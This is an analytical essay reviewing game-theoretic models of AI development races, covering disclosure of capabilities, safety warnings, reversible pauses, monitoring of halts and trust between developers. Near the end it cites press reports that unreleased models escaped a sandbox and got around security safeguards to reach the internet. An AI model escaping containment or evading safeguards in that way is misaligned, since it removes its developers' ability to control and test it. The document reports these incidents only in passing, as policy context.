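If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to that team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader takes precautions only up to the point where these values are equal, which is a safety level of Δ/e (capped at 1). With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

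The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on μ, the importance of capability, and e, the enmity between teams. When μ is large, public knowledge is far worse. A race under public knowledge is dangerous if the second team is close to the first, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ. A race under private knowledge is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ². With an enmity of 1, raising μ from 10 to 20 halves the risk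 under public knowledge, from 9.7 to 4.9 per cent, but cuts the risk under private knowledge to about a quarter, from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent.

When μ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the first row of the table. In that case, a team that knows only its own capability may cut corners to beat a rival it would have beaten anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. Secrecy may thus make a race less intense but also prevent an agreement that would end it.

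### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research seldom works like this, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They model two states racing to build a powerful military technology, with the same choice between safety and speed. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

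e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. They write η for enmity. The new number, m, is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

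Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when more effort reliably brings more progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required. Spending on the American project rose to 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944. Its scientists went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

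In this model, disclosure can either reduce or increase competition. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less because cutting corners would change little. If they learn that they are close, both sacrifice a little safety because doing so could decide the race.

The second effect is easiest to calculate for two states with equal capability. Each wins half the time. By reducing its safety slightly, a state raises its chance of winning at a rate of m/4, and each extra chance is worth η·s. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives a safety level of

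s = 2/(m·η),

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both states keep full precautions as long as m is below about 2.2. At m = 6 their safety level falls to 0.37, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster, and at m = 10 it falls to 0.22.

Suppose that m is still 6 but one state is ahead by a full unit of capability, as much as the other could gain by abandoning all precautions. Solving the same equations numerically shows that the leader takes full precautions, while the laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.30 but wins just 15 per cent of the time. The overall chance of disaster is about 10 per cent. Learning the gap therefore improves safety if the gap is large, and greatly reduces it if the states are level.

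### Which effect wins

To find the overall effect of disclosure, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible gaps in capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and less dangerous above 6. A state that dropped all its precautions against an equally capable and fully careful rival would win 73 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time at m = 6. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous only when dropping all precautions makes winning almost certain.

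The reason is how quickly states become more careful as luck begins to matter. In a close public race the scores are nearly equal, so even a little luck greatly weakens the link between corner-cutting and victory, and both states take more precautions. Under private knowledge the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck hardly changes who wins, and the weaker states stay reckless until luck matters more.

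The crossover at 6 is specific to those values. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply again. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, they give a risk of about 49 per cent under both public and private knowledge. With a μ of 3, the risk is 27 per cent under public knowledge and 13 per cent under private knowledge. A regulator would therefore need to know how much both capability and luck matter.

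As in the earlier model, a state that does not even know its own capability takes no more risk than one that does. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the losing state's work can cause a disaster, for example through tests during development. This possibility raises the risk regardless of what the states know, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

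In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the earlier model would predict. They attribute this to the uncertainty of research, since even companies that know they are close may not find a small and unreliable advantage worth the risk of an accident. They tentatively recommend openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

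Emery-Xu and colleagues' case for publishing capabilities would be weaker if the field matured enough for companies to forecast how much a larger training run would improve a model, because the race would then be more decisive than one that depended on an unpredictable new idea. They also note that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could do harm for the same reason, since rivals act on how decisive they believe the race to be.

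### Evidence from past races and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to historical races. The Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 made it public that the gap between the two countries was small, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite in January 1958. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and few try to catch up.

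Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build long-range missiles as an example of private knowledge and a large gap between rivals. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. This is doubtful, because the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

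These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories. An experiment gives more direct evidence on how people respond to being ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing in each round between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, and those who were ahead took fewer. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the analysis's two fullest versions. If the finding holds up, it supports the worry about close races but casts some doubt on the hope that a developer will relax when it learns it is behind.

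### When progress shows whether a rival has kept its word

News of progress can also support restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that choose how fast to advance. Disaster can strike only when their technology is ahead of safety research. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the developers' top speed, and they can choose to keep pace with it. But each sees the other's new technology only when it is deployed, after a lag of L. A developer that secretly switches to top speed can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out and starts racing too.

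A longer lag makes this more tempting. For example, let r be 0.3, α 0.5, β 0.25 and g 0.5, with a constant hazard whenever technology is ahead of safety. Under the formulas, if the hazard is 0.2 a year, the developers can sustain joint restraint with a lag of up to about four and a half years. If the hazard is 0.15, the limit is about 14 months. Below 0.125, they cannot sustain it with any lag, because each developer would rather race than keep pace even if its rival saw everything immediately.

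This result is consistent with the earlier ones because a rival's progress shows something different here. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, chance decides each team's capability, so a high capability shows only that a team is strong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers start at the same level and choose their speed, so an unexpectedly advanced rival must have broken the agreement. Seeing a rival's progress sooner makes a breach less profitable, provided the developers have an agreement and can respond to a breach.

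A rival that discovered that a real company was surprisingly advanced might not know whether the company had broken an agreement or been lucky with an idea.

### Warnings that hint at progress

In the cases discussed so far, rivals either have information about each other or lack it, but in practice a developer can often choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies this choice for a laboratory that discovers its own technology is dangerous.

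The paper opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Competitors could also learn from the warning that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding them. Ding says that public records cannot show whether the warning changed any competitor's plans, and the announcement included test results that revealed the model's abilities directly. There is clearer evidence that companies respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

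In Ding's model, laboratory A may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders take precautions and the risk of an accident falls. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not reveal how advanced A's research is. A's rival, B, then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate.

The warning pushes B in both directions. It makes accelerating look riskier, because the hazard is now confirmed. But advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often than others, so the warning also suggests that A is advanced. If B could still catch up, that gives it more to gain by hurrying. (If A's lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage B, much as states that learn they are far apart compete less.)

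Let q be the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, and let u be the probability of an advanced rival at which B breaks even by accelerating. Ding proves that voluntary warnings lead to pursuit with some probability if q is above u, and never otherwise.

For instance, suppose catching up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. Accelerating lowers B's payoff by 2, or by 4 once the hazard is confirmed. With the hazard confirmed, B breaks even when the chance that A is advanced is 4/10, so u is 0.4. If 60 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, q is 0.6. That exceeds u, so the hint of progress outweighs the confirmed hazard and B would accelerate after a finding picked at random.

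### Why advanced laboratories stay silent

A decides whether to publish, so the findings B hears about are not a random sample. Publishing a warning is worth b to A, including the benefit of a lower accident risk and any outside reward. Preparing the warning reduces A's payoff by an amount that varies from case to case, with every value between 0 and C equally likely. If B accelerates, A loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.

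Suppose K_L = 1, K_H = 2, b = 1.4 and C = 5, with q and u as above. If B never responded to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would publish 28 per cent of their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 60 per cent of warnings, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by publishing, so it would never publish. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

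The outcome therefore has to lie in between. Ding shows that B accelerates with probability b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here b† is 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/0.2 = 2.8, so B accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 2 × 0.5 = 1 from pursuit, so it publishes when preparing the warning costs less than 0.4, which happens with probability 0.4/5 = 0.08. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5 and publishes with probability 0.9/5 = 0.18.

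The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is then

(0.6 × 0.08) / (0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.4.

This equals u, so B is indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its plan. So many advanced laboratories stay silent for fear of pursuit that a warning is much weaker evidence of progress than a randomly chosen finding would be. Because warnings are burdensome to prepare, defenders would hear of only 28 per cent of dangerous findings even without pursuit, and fear of pursuit cuts that to 12 per cent.

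### What a reporting subsidy does

A regulator might try to solve this by rewarding laboratories that publish warnings, which raises b. More laboratories of both kinds then publish. If B responded as before, warnings would become stronger evidence of progress and B would always want to accelerate. B therefore accelerates more often, until it has deterred enough advanced laboratories from publishing that the chance of a warning coming from one is back to 40 per cent.

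The table shows the effect in the same example. Its last column uses the figures from Ding's numerical illustration, in which a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4.

| Value of a warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Average change in accident risk per dangerous finding, in percentage points |
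|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 6% | 13.5% | 37.5% | −0.135 |
| 1.4 | 8% | 18% | 50% | −0.12 |
| 2.1 | 12% | 27% | 75% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 16% | 36% | 100% | +0.24 |

Doubling b from 1.4 to 2.8 doubles both the number of warnings and the chance of pursuit after each one, so B accelerates four times as often. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings would see twice as many, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily conclude that the subsidy had worked.

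The mix stays exactly the same only because B has a single break-even point. If acceleration costs some rivals more than others, Ding finds that a subsidy raises the share of advanced laboratories somewhat. The subsidy still raises both reporting and pursuit.

If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when it expects the warning to reduce the risk even after allowing for pursuit. Voluntary warnings therefore make accidents less likely without an outside reward. But the laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so it may publish too little. If it does, a modest subsidy for warnings lowers the risk further, but a large one raises it.

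### A confidential channel

Ding also considers letting laboratories report to defenders without telling rivals. A confidential report may reach fewer defenders and so be worth less to the laboratory, but it doesn't provoke rivals into pursuit.

Suppose that in the example a confidential report is worth 1.2 and a public warning 1.4. An advanced laboratory gains 0.2 by going public but loses 2 if B then accelerates, so it is indifferent between the two channels when the chance of B accelerating is 0.2/2, or 10 per cent. Above that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would no longer have a reason to react to public warnings. The chance that B accelerates after a public warning therefore falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Advanced laboratories now report 24 per cent of their dangerous findings instead of 8, and about half of those reports are confidential. Other laboratories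 report 26 per cent instead of 18, all publicly.

The chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory is still 40 per cent. In Ding's own illustration, which uses different values, a confidential channel cuts the chance of pursuit from 61 to 8 per cent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

This works only if the channel is secure. If B learned of confidential reports, they would reveal as much to B as public warnings do. Each laboratory would also have to believe that the channel was secure, which requires trusting the institution that runs it, not the rival.

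### Why trust in a rival's rationality does not help

Every developer in these models is rational, and all of them know it, so trust in the sense used so far is complete (p = 1). Better information can still make the race more dangerous. B accelerates because it benefits from catching up, not because it doubts A's rationality or fears that A will never stop.

Trust makes transparency about a stop more valuable, because a developer that stops first is counting on a rational rival to follow. But a rational rival may respond to news of progress by going faster, so more trust in its rationality gives a developer no reason to feel safer about revealing its progress.

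Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust between groups, shared technology and joint projects could reduce enmity, which would change what the teams want and not just what they believe. When μ is 10 in their model, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 under public knowledge roughly halves the risk, from 9.7 to 4.9 per cent.

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators monitor a company. Evaluators with an employee's access would learn both whether the company had halted and how advanced it was. Letting them in would carry a security risk, and they would also have to decide what to pass on. If they told rivals only whether the company had halted, rivals could learn of a halt sooner without finding out who was ahead.

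However, even a bare report of a halt may reveal something about progress. If developers usually halt because they have found something dangerous, a halt resembles one of Ding's warnings, and a rival might take it as a sign that the company had got far enough to find it. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's race because the developers' levels are never in doubt. If levels could differ, a developer that discovered its halted rival was a year ahead would have a reason to race for another year to catch up. That year would add no risk if, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, only moving the frontier is dangerous. But if each developer's own experiments can cause a disaster, the first to stop would have to expect even a perfectly rational rival to keep going, and the danger would last until that rival caught up.

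## What changes when stopping is reversible, risk persists or more developers race

Anthropic meant to resume training after its delay of at least six weeks, and most companies that pause can also start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent. They also assume that there are only two developers, that the danger does not depend on how many are racing, and that it ends once both have stopped. They prove some results without the last three assumptions but only remark on reversible stopping.

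### When a stop can be undone

The proof that the race never passes the ceiling relies on stops being permanent. If A stops for good at the ceiling, B knows it can end the danger by stopping too, but B loses that assurance if A can restart. If B expects A to resume as soon as B stops, B does better to keep racing, and A then gains nothing by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that threats to resume can sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

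*Racing to Ruin* does not prove this, and a proof would have to show that the threats are worth carrying out. Past the ceiling, a developer that is slightly ahead has a reason to wait while its rival catches up. Only the frontier is dangerous, so waiting removes the hazard, and the hazard outweighs the gain from further progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that endless racing remains possible, but this does not settle the matter because the paper uses a more permissive test of equilibrium.

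Below the ceiling, the freedom to restart can help. When stops are permanent, a developer that sees its rival stop there prefers to keep racing, and the rival cannot respond. When stops are reversible, the rival rejoins the race if the developer keeps going. Fudenberg and Koh remark that this threat can support an efficient early stop, but again they give no theorem.

The race with constant rates shows how the threat could work. Suppose the discount rate r is 0.3, the hazard λ is 0.4, the own-progress gain α is 0.5 and the erosion β is 0.25. The hazard is always below the own-progress gain, so there is no ceiling. If stops were permanent, at least one developer would race forever and disaster would be certain. But a joint halt is worth 1/r = 3.33 to each developer, compared with 2.22 for racing forever.

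Suppose both halt, and each will resume for good if it detects that the other has restarted. The threat is credible because a developer whose rival is racing does best to race as well. Secretly restarting raises the value of a developer's business by α − λ, or 10 per cent a year. But at a rate ω the rival detects the restart, and the value falls by a third, from 3.33 to 2.22. The halt therefore holds if ω/3 is at least 0.1, which allows an average delay of up to 3 years and 4 months. The general condition is

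ω ≥ (α − λ) · [1 + r/(λ − α + β)].

| Hazard (λ) | Longest average delay in detecting a restart |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8 years |
| 0.40 | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.35 | 20 months |
| 0.30 | 8.6 months |
| 0.25 or less | No halt holds |

In this example, monitoring has to detect a restart rather than a stop, so a regulator would have to keep it running for as long as the halt lasted. Even then, monitoring would not guarantee a halt, because both developers racing forever is an equilibrium however fast detection is.

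A developer also loses less by stopping first if it can resume later. In the original calibration, with a hazard of 1, stopping permanently when the rival never follows cuts a developer's value from 1.18 to 0.74. Halting for a three-month trial and then returning to racing cuts it only to 1.05. The trial has to last long enough for the rival to notice the halt and for the developer to notice the rival's response. A rival may also hesitate to follow a halt that could end in three months.

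Faster news might also do less harm when stops are reversible. If stops are permanent, faster news tempts a developer to race past an agreed date while it verifies that its rival has stopped, and the rival cannot retaliate. If the rival could resume, it would see sooner that the developer was still racing and could start racing again. The results on trust cover only permanent stops, so it is an open question whether this would be enough to protect an agreement between developers that doubt each other.

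### Whether better information helps when players can retaliate

Economists study this kind of retaliation with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. They have long asked whether players cooperate more easily when they see more of each other's behaviour.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, gives the standard affirmative answer. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second. Kandori proved that a more informative signal expands the set of payoffs that players can sustain without randomising. For signals that everyone sees, this is because players who liked an arrangement under the noisier signal can agree to add the noise back and carry on as before.

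Under Kandori's result, every old arrangement remains possible, including the bad ones. A sharper public report on whether each developer is still halted could make a halt easier to sustain, but the result does not rule out endless racing. The argument for the result also fails when each player receives its own private information, because nobody can make a player ignore what it has learned.

Delaying reports can even help cooperation when monitoring produces false alarms. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder if monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low.

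For example, suppose a monitor reports each month on whether a developer has restarted. It raises an alarm in 50 per cent of months when the developer is racing and 5 per cent of months when it is not. Let G be the developer's gain from a month of secret racing. Racing raises the chance of an alarm by 45 percentage points, so the developer must lose at least 2.2G from the response to an alarm for the threat to deter it. A developer that never races still faces that response in 5 per cent of months and loses an average of 0.11G a month.

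The monitor could instead release its reports two at a time, with the rival responding only if both raise an alarm. Cheating in one of the months raises the chance of two alarms from 0.25 to 2.5 per cent, so the response must inflict a loss of about 44G to deter cheating. But two false alarms are so rare that the average loss from them is 0.11G every two months, half as much as before. The monitor has to hold back the first report, because a developer that saw a clean one could race through the second month without risking a response. The players also have to be patient, since only players who care about the distant future can lose as much as 44G.

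This benefit disappears in Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, because the signal there has no false alarms. The benefit could matter for a real pause if monitors had to infer a restart from something ambiguous, such as electricity use. The race also has a danger that the example leaves out, because an undetected restart can cause a disaster while the monitor waits to report it.

Players can also cooperate despite delays they did not choose. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) has players wait to respond until the news has probably reached everyone. Suppose players act monthly and news arrives at most two months late. They can treat January, April and July as one game, February, May and August as another, and March, June and September as a third. By April, everyone knows what happened in January. Rounds of each game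 are three months apart, so a player that values next month at 99 per cent of this month values the next round at about 97 per cent of this one. A bounded delay therefore has the same effect as making players less patient, and sufficiently patient players can still cooperate. The paper extends the idea to delays with no upper limit in two settings. In the first, there are only two players and any news that arrives is almost perfectly accurate. In the second, players can also send each other messages in every period.

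Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lectures 5–6* that players in a repeated game face the same choice each period, with no built-in link between periods. In a technology race, however, a developer that races secretly in January still has the extra technology in February. Patience therefore cannot make up for every delay. In the reversible race above with a hazard of 0.4, the average delay must be under ten years however patient the developers are.

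### What cartels hide from each other

Companies that fix prices illegally face a similar problem, since each gains by cheating if the others keep to the agreement. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, note that several European cartels worked to hide information from their own members. Firms in the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so they saw only the total.

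Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of transparency in a cartel. It makes cheating easier to detect, helps the cartel adapt its prices to market conditions, and shows each firm when and where cheating would be most profitable. They prove that the third effect can dominate when each firm has a home market and the others agree to stay out. A firm can tell when a rival enters its home market, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own prices. Information about other markets would only help it choose which one to enter if it cheats.

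*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes a bidding ring that, when it feared defection, hid the winning bid from the members it had chosen to lose. A member who tried to undercut the winner then risked breaking the agreement and still losing the auction.

Restarting during a pause is like entering a rival's market, and the rival's technology level is like demand in that market. A developer that knows it is only slightly behind can time a secret restart to put itself ahead. This is a reason for a monitor to report restarts quickly but keep technology levels confidential. The comparison has limits, because Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite their own results showing that full transparency is best for cartels in some other markets. In their examples with all three effects, the best level of transparency is higher when firms are more patient and lower when demand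 changes slowly. Technology levels change slowly during a pause, so information about them would stay useful to a cheat for a long time.

### When the danger outlasts the race

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology whose hazard persists after development ends, at the level it had reached. A safe profit of π a year is worth π/r, but the same profit exposed to a permanent hazard λ is worth only π/(r + λ).

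Further progress raises π at the proportional rate α and raises r + λ at the proportional rate λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows. The developer already bears the existing hazard whether it stops or not, so only the increase counts. It stops when

α ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in every equilibrium, no developer advances past the level at which this condition first holds for tied developers. The proof covers any finite number of developers, but it requires instant detection and common knowledge of rationality. It also assumes that the gap between the two sides of the condition narrows steadily as a developer advances alone.

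If the hazard is flat, λ′ is zero and the condition for stopping never holds, however severe the danger is. A higher level of risk also prolongs the race. Suppose the hazard is growing by 0.1 a year, r is 0.1 and α is 0.3. With a hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5, which is above α, so the developer stops. With a hazard of 0.4, it is 0.2, which is below α, so the developer continues because it has less future left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The discount rate, which did not affect the original ceiling, now matters too, and a less patient developer goes further.

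The numerical race that ended at a level of 3.47 has no ceiling under this rule. Its hazard grows at 40 per cent a year, so the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, while the own-progress gain is 0.8 when the two developers are tied. One developer might still drop out, and the other would then stop once it was far enough ahead, but the two would never stop together.

Transparency and trust cannot help if a joint stop is worth less than racing. In the original calibration with constant rates, a joint stop was worth 10 and racing forever was worth 1.18. If the full hazard of 1 persists after a stop, a joint stop is worth only 1/1.1 = 0.91, and both developers prefer to race even if each is certain that the other would stop.

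In practice, only part of the danger might persist. If a constant hazard falls from λ to φλ after both developers stop, the same calculation shows that a developer whose rival has stopped will also stop only if (1 − φ)λ, the hazard that stopping removes, is at least α. With λ at 1 and α at 0.5, stopping has to remove at least half the hazard. Making existing systems safer could therefore encourage developers to stop building new ones, whereas in the original model a less dangerous technology prolonged the race.

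### When each active developer adds to the danger

If each developer runs dangerous experiments, the hazard might rise with the number of active developers instead of depending only on the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with instant detection and full trust, the frontier still cannot pass the point where a developer's gain from its own progress, when it is tied with its rivals, falls to the hazard created by a *single* racer. The last developer still racing faces only that hazard, so the proof works backwards from its decision.

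The extra danger that rivals create does not lower this limit. If two racers in the numerical example produced twice the hazard of one, the limit would stay at 3.47, but the chance of disaster by the time both reached it would rise from 78 to 95 per cent. This is only an upper limit, so the developers might stop earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that a first stop could even embolden the remaining developer by making the race less dangerous for it. In the example with constant rates, the hazard is 1 when both developers race. If it fell to 0.45 when only one raced, then after A stopped, B's gain of 0.5 from its own progress would exceed the hazard. Racing alone would be worth 20 to B and stopping would be worth 10, so B would never stop.

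A still gains by stopping alone, because its value rises from 1.18 to 1.25. Each developer would therefore rather stop alone than have both race, but would most like the other to stop instead. Better transparency doesn't solve this problem, because B keeps racing even when it sees immediately that A has stopped. Disaster remains certain, although it will probably come later.

### More than two developers

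With instant detection and full trust, the original ceiling still applies for any number of developers. Fudenberg and Koh explain that each developer that stops at the ceiling knows the others will see it stop. Each of the others knows that the rest would see it stop too, and so on until only one developer is left, and that developer prefers to stop.

Adding developers may raise the ceiling, however. If n developers in the numerical race share the market according to the same formula, each one's gain from its own progress when they are level is g + γ(1 − 1/n). This gain rises from 0.8 with two developers to 1.1 with five, because each has more of the market left to win. The ceiling then rises from 3.47 to 4.26, and the chance of disaster before they reach it rises from 78 to 89 per cent. If they could bind themselves to a common stopping level, they would still choose 1.01.

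Delays in detecting a stop also add more risk when there are more developers. Suppose the hazard is 1 per year and each rival independently takes a month on average to detect the first stop, then stops immediately. The chance of disaster before the last rival stops is 8 per cent with one rival and 16 per cent with four.

The effect on trust is larger. If a developer has n rivals and each is independently rational with probability p, all of them are rational with probability pⁿ. The danger remains if even one rival never stops. The table shows how much a developer must trust each rival in order to stop first when detection is instant, using the payoffs of the two-developer race in both calibrations.

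| Rivals (n) | Chance all are rational if p is 90% | Trust needed in each (r = 0.1, λ = 1) | Trust needed in each (r = 0.3, λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 2 | 81% | 22% | 52% |
| 4 | 66% | 47% | 72% |
| 9 | 39% | 71% | 87% |

These are minimum figures because they rest on the assumption that every rational rival also stops. A rational rival might keep going if it doubted the others, although each one that stops leaves fewer to doubt. No theorem yet describes all the equilibria of such a race, since Fudenberg and Koh prove their results on trust only for two developers whose types are independent and who trust each other equally.

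Developers that resemble one another could be easier or harder to stop. If each of ten developers has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that all ten are rational is 35 per cent when their types are independent and 90 per cent when they are certain to be of the same type. But a single cause, such as a government order to keep racing, could also turn every developer in a country into one that never stops.

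Unequal trust may be less of an obstacle, at least between two developers that can each see immediately when the other stops. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is rational, while B thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that A is. In the original calibration, A will stop first, although B would not. A rational B will then stop too, because it has seen A stop and no longer needs to trust it. With several developers, or with slow detection, B would still have to judge whether the others were going to stop.

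## Evidence on detecting a stop and on whether rivals follow

The calculations so far have used invented values of ω and p, and there is little evidence on either for real AI developers. The evidence on detecting a stop consists mostly of arguments about what satellites and inspectors could detect, plus a few recent pauses that became public. The evidence on whether rivals follow comes from a laboratory experiment and from what AI companies did in 2026.

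### What an outsider can see of a halt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that no state could reliably hide a project to build superintelligent AI. With present methods, such a project needs enormous data centres, and other countries can watch their construction by satellite. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could catch what satellites miss. The paper discusses whether these methods would work, but doesn't estimate how long any of them would take.

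Their argument is also stronger for detecting a start than a stop. A new data centre suggests that a project has begun, but a company that halts training still has the buildings and chips and can use them to serve its customers. From outside, the data centre may look much the same whether or not it is still training a new model.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. If the delay began when the run was due to start, Anthropic disclosed it within 30 days. A rival might have needed much longer to detect the halt if Anthropic had not announced it.

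Even after the announcement, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from a normal gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the later stages. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

This ambiguity could delay recognition of a real halt by months, even if an outsider can see perfectly whether a large training run is under way. Suppose ordinary gaps between runs last two months on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. An outsider who initially gives a 50 per cent chance that an idle spell is a real halt would need to see 4.4 months of idleness to become 90 per cent confident. An outsider who starts at 10 per cent would need 8.8 months.

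A company that others distrust has to stay idle for longer before anyone believes it has stopped, so low trust would also slow detection when the evidence is ambiguous. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves this out because its signal is never ambiguous.

Press reports can also leave it unclear whether and when a developer has stopped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) said the company was still weighing whether to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards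 and reached the internet. These reports may describe one pause or two. A rival relying on them would have struggled to tell when OpenAI had stopped, or for how long.

Evaluators inside the company could answer such questions faster, because they could see its training schedule and talk to its staff. Amodei compares the evaluators he proposes to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

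A company that wants to stop first needs its rivals to see that it has stopped. It can raise the relevant ω on its own by letting evaluators in, provided that its rivals believe the evaluators. A company that prefers to wait and verify has a harder task, because it needs its rivals to let evaluators in.

### How secrecy limits inspection

Inspection can also reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, uses this problem to explain the scarcity of arms-control treaties. As Katzke and Futerman summarise the argument, a state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may expose military secrets. An inspector who checks that an army lacks one kind of weapon may find out which kinds it has. A treaty is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough for each state to trust the other to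 comply, but not so intrusive that either would rather pay for an arms race.

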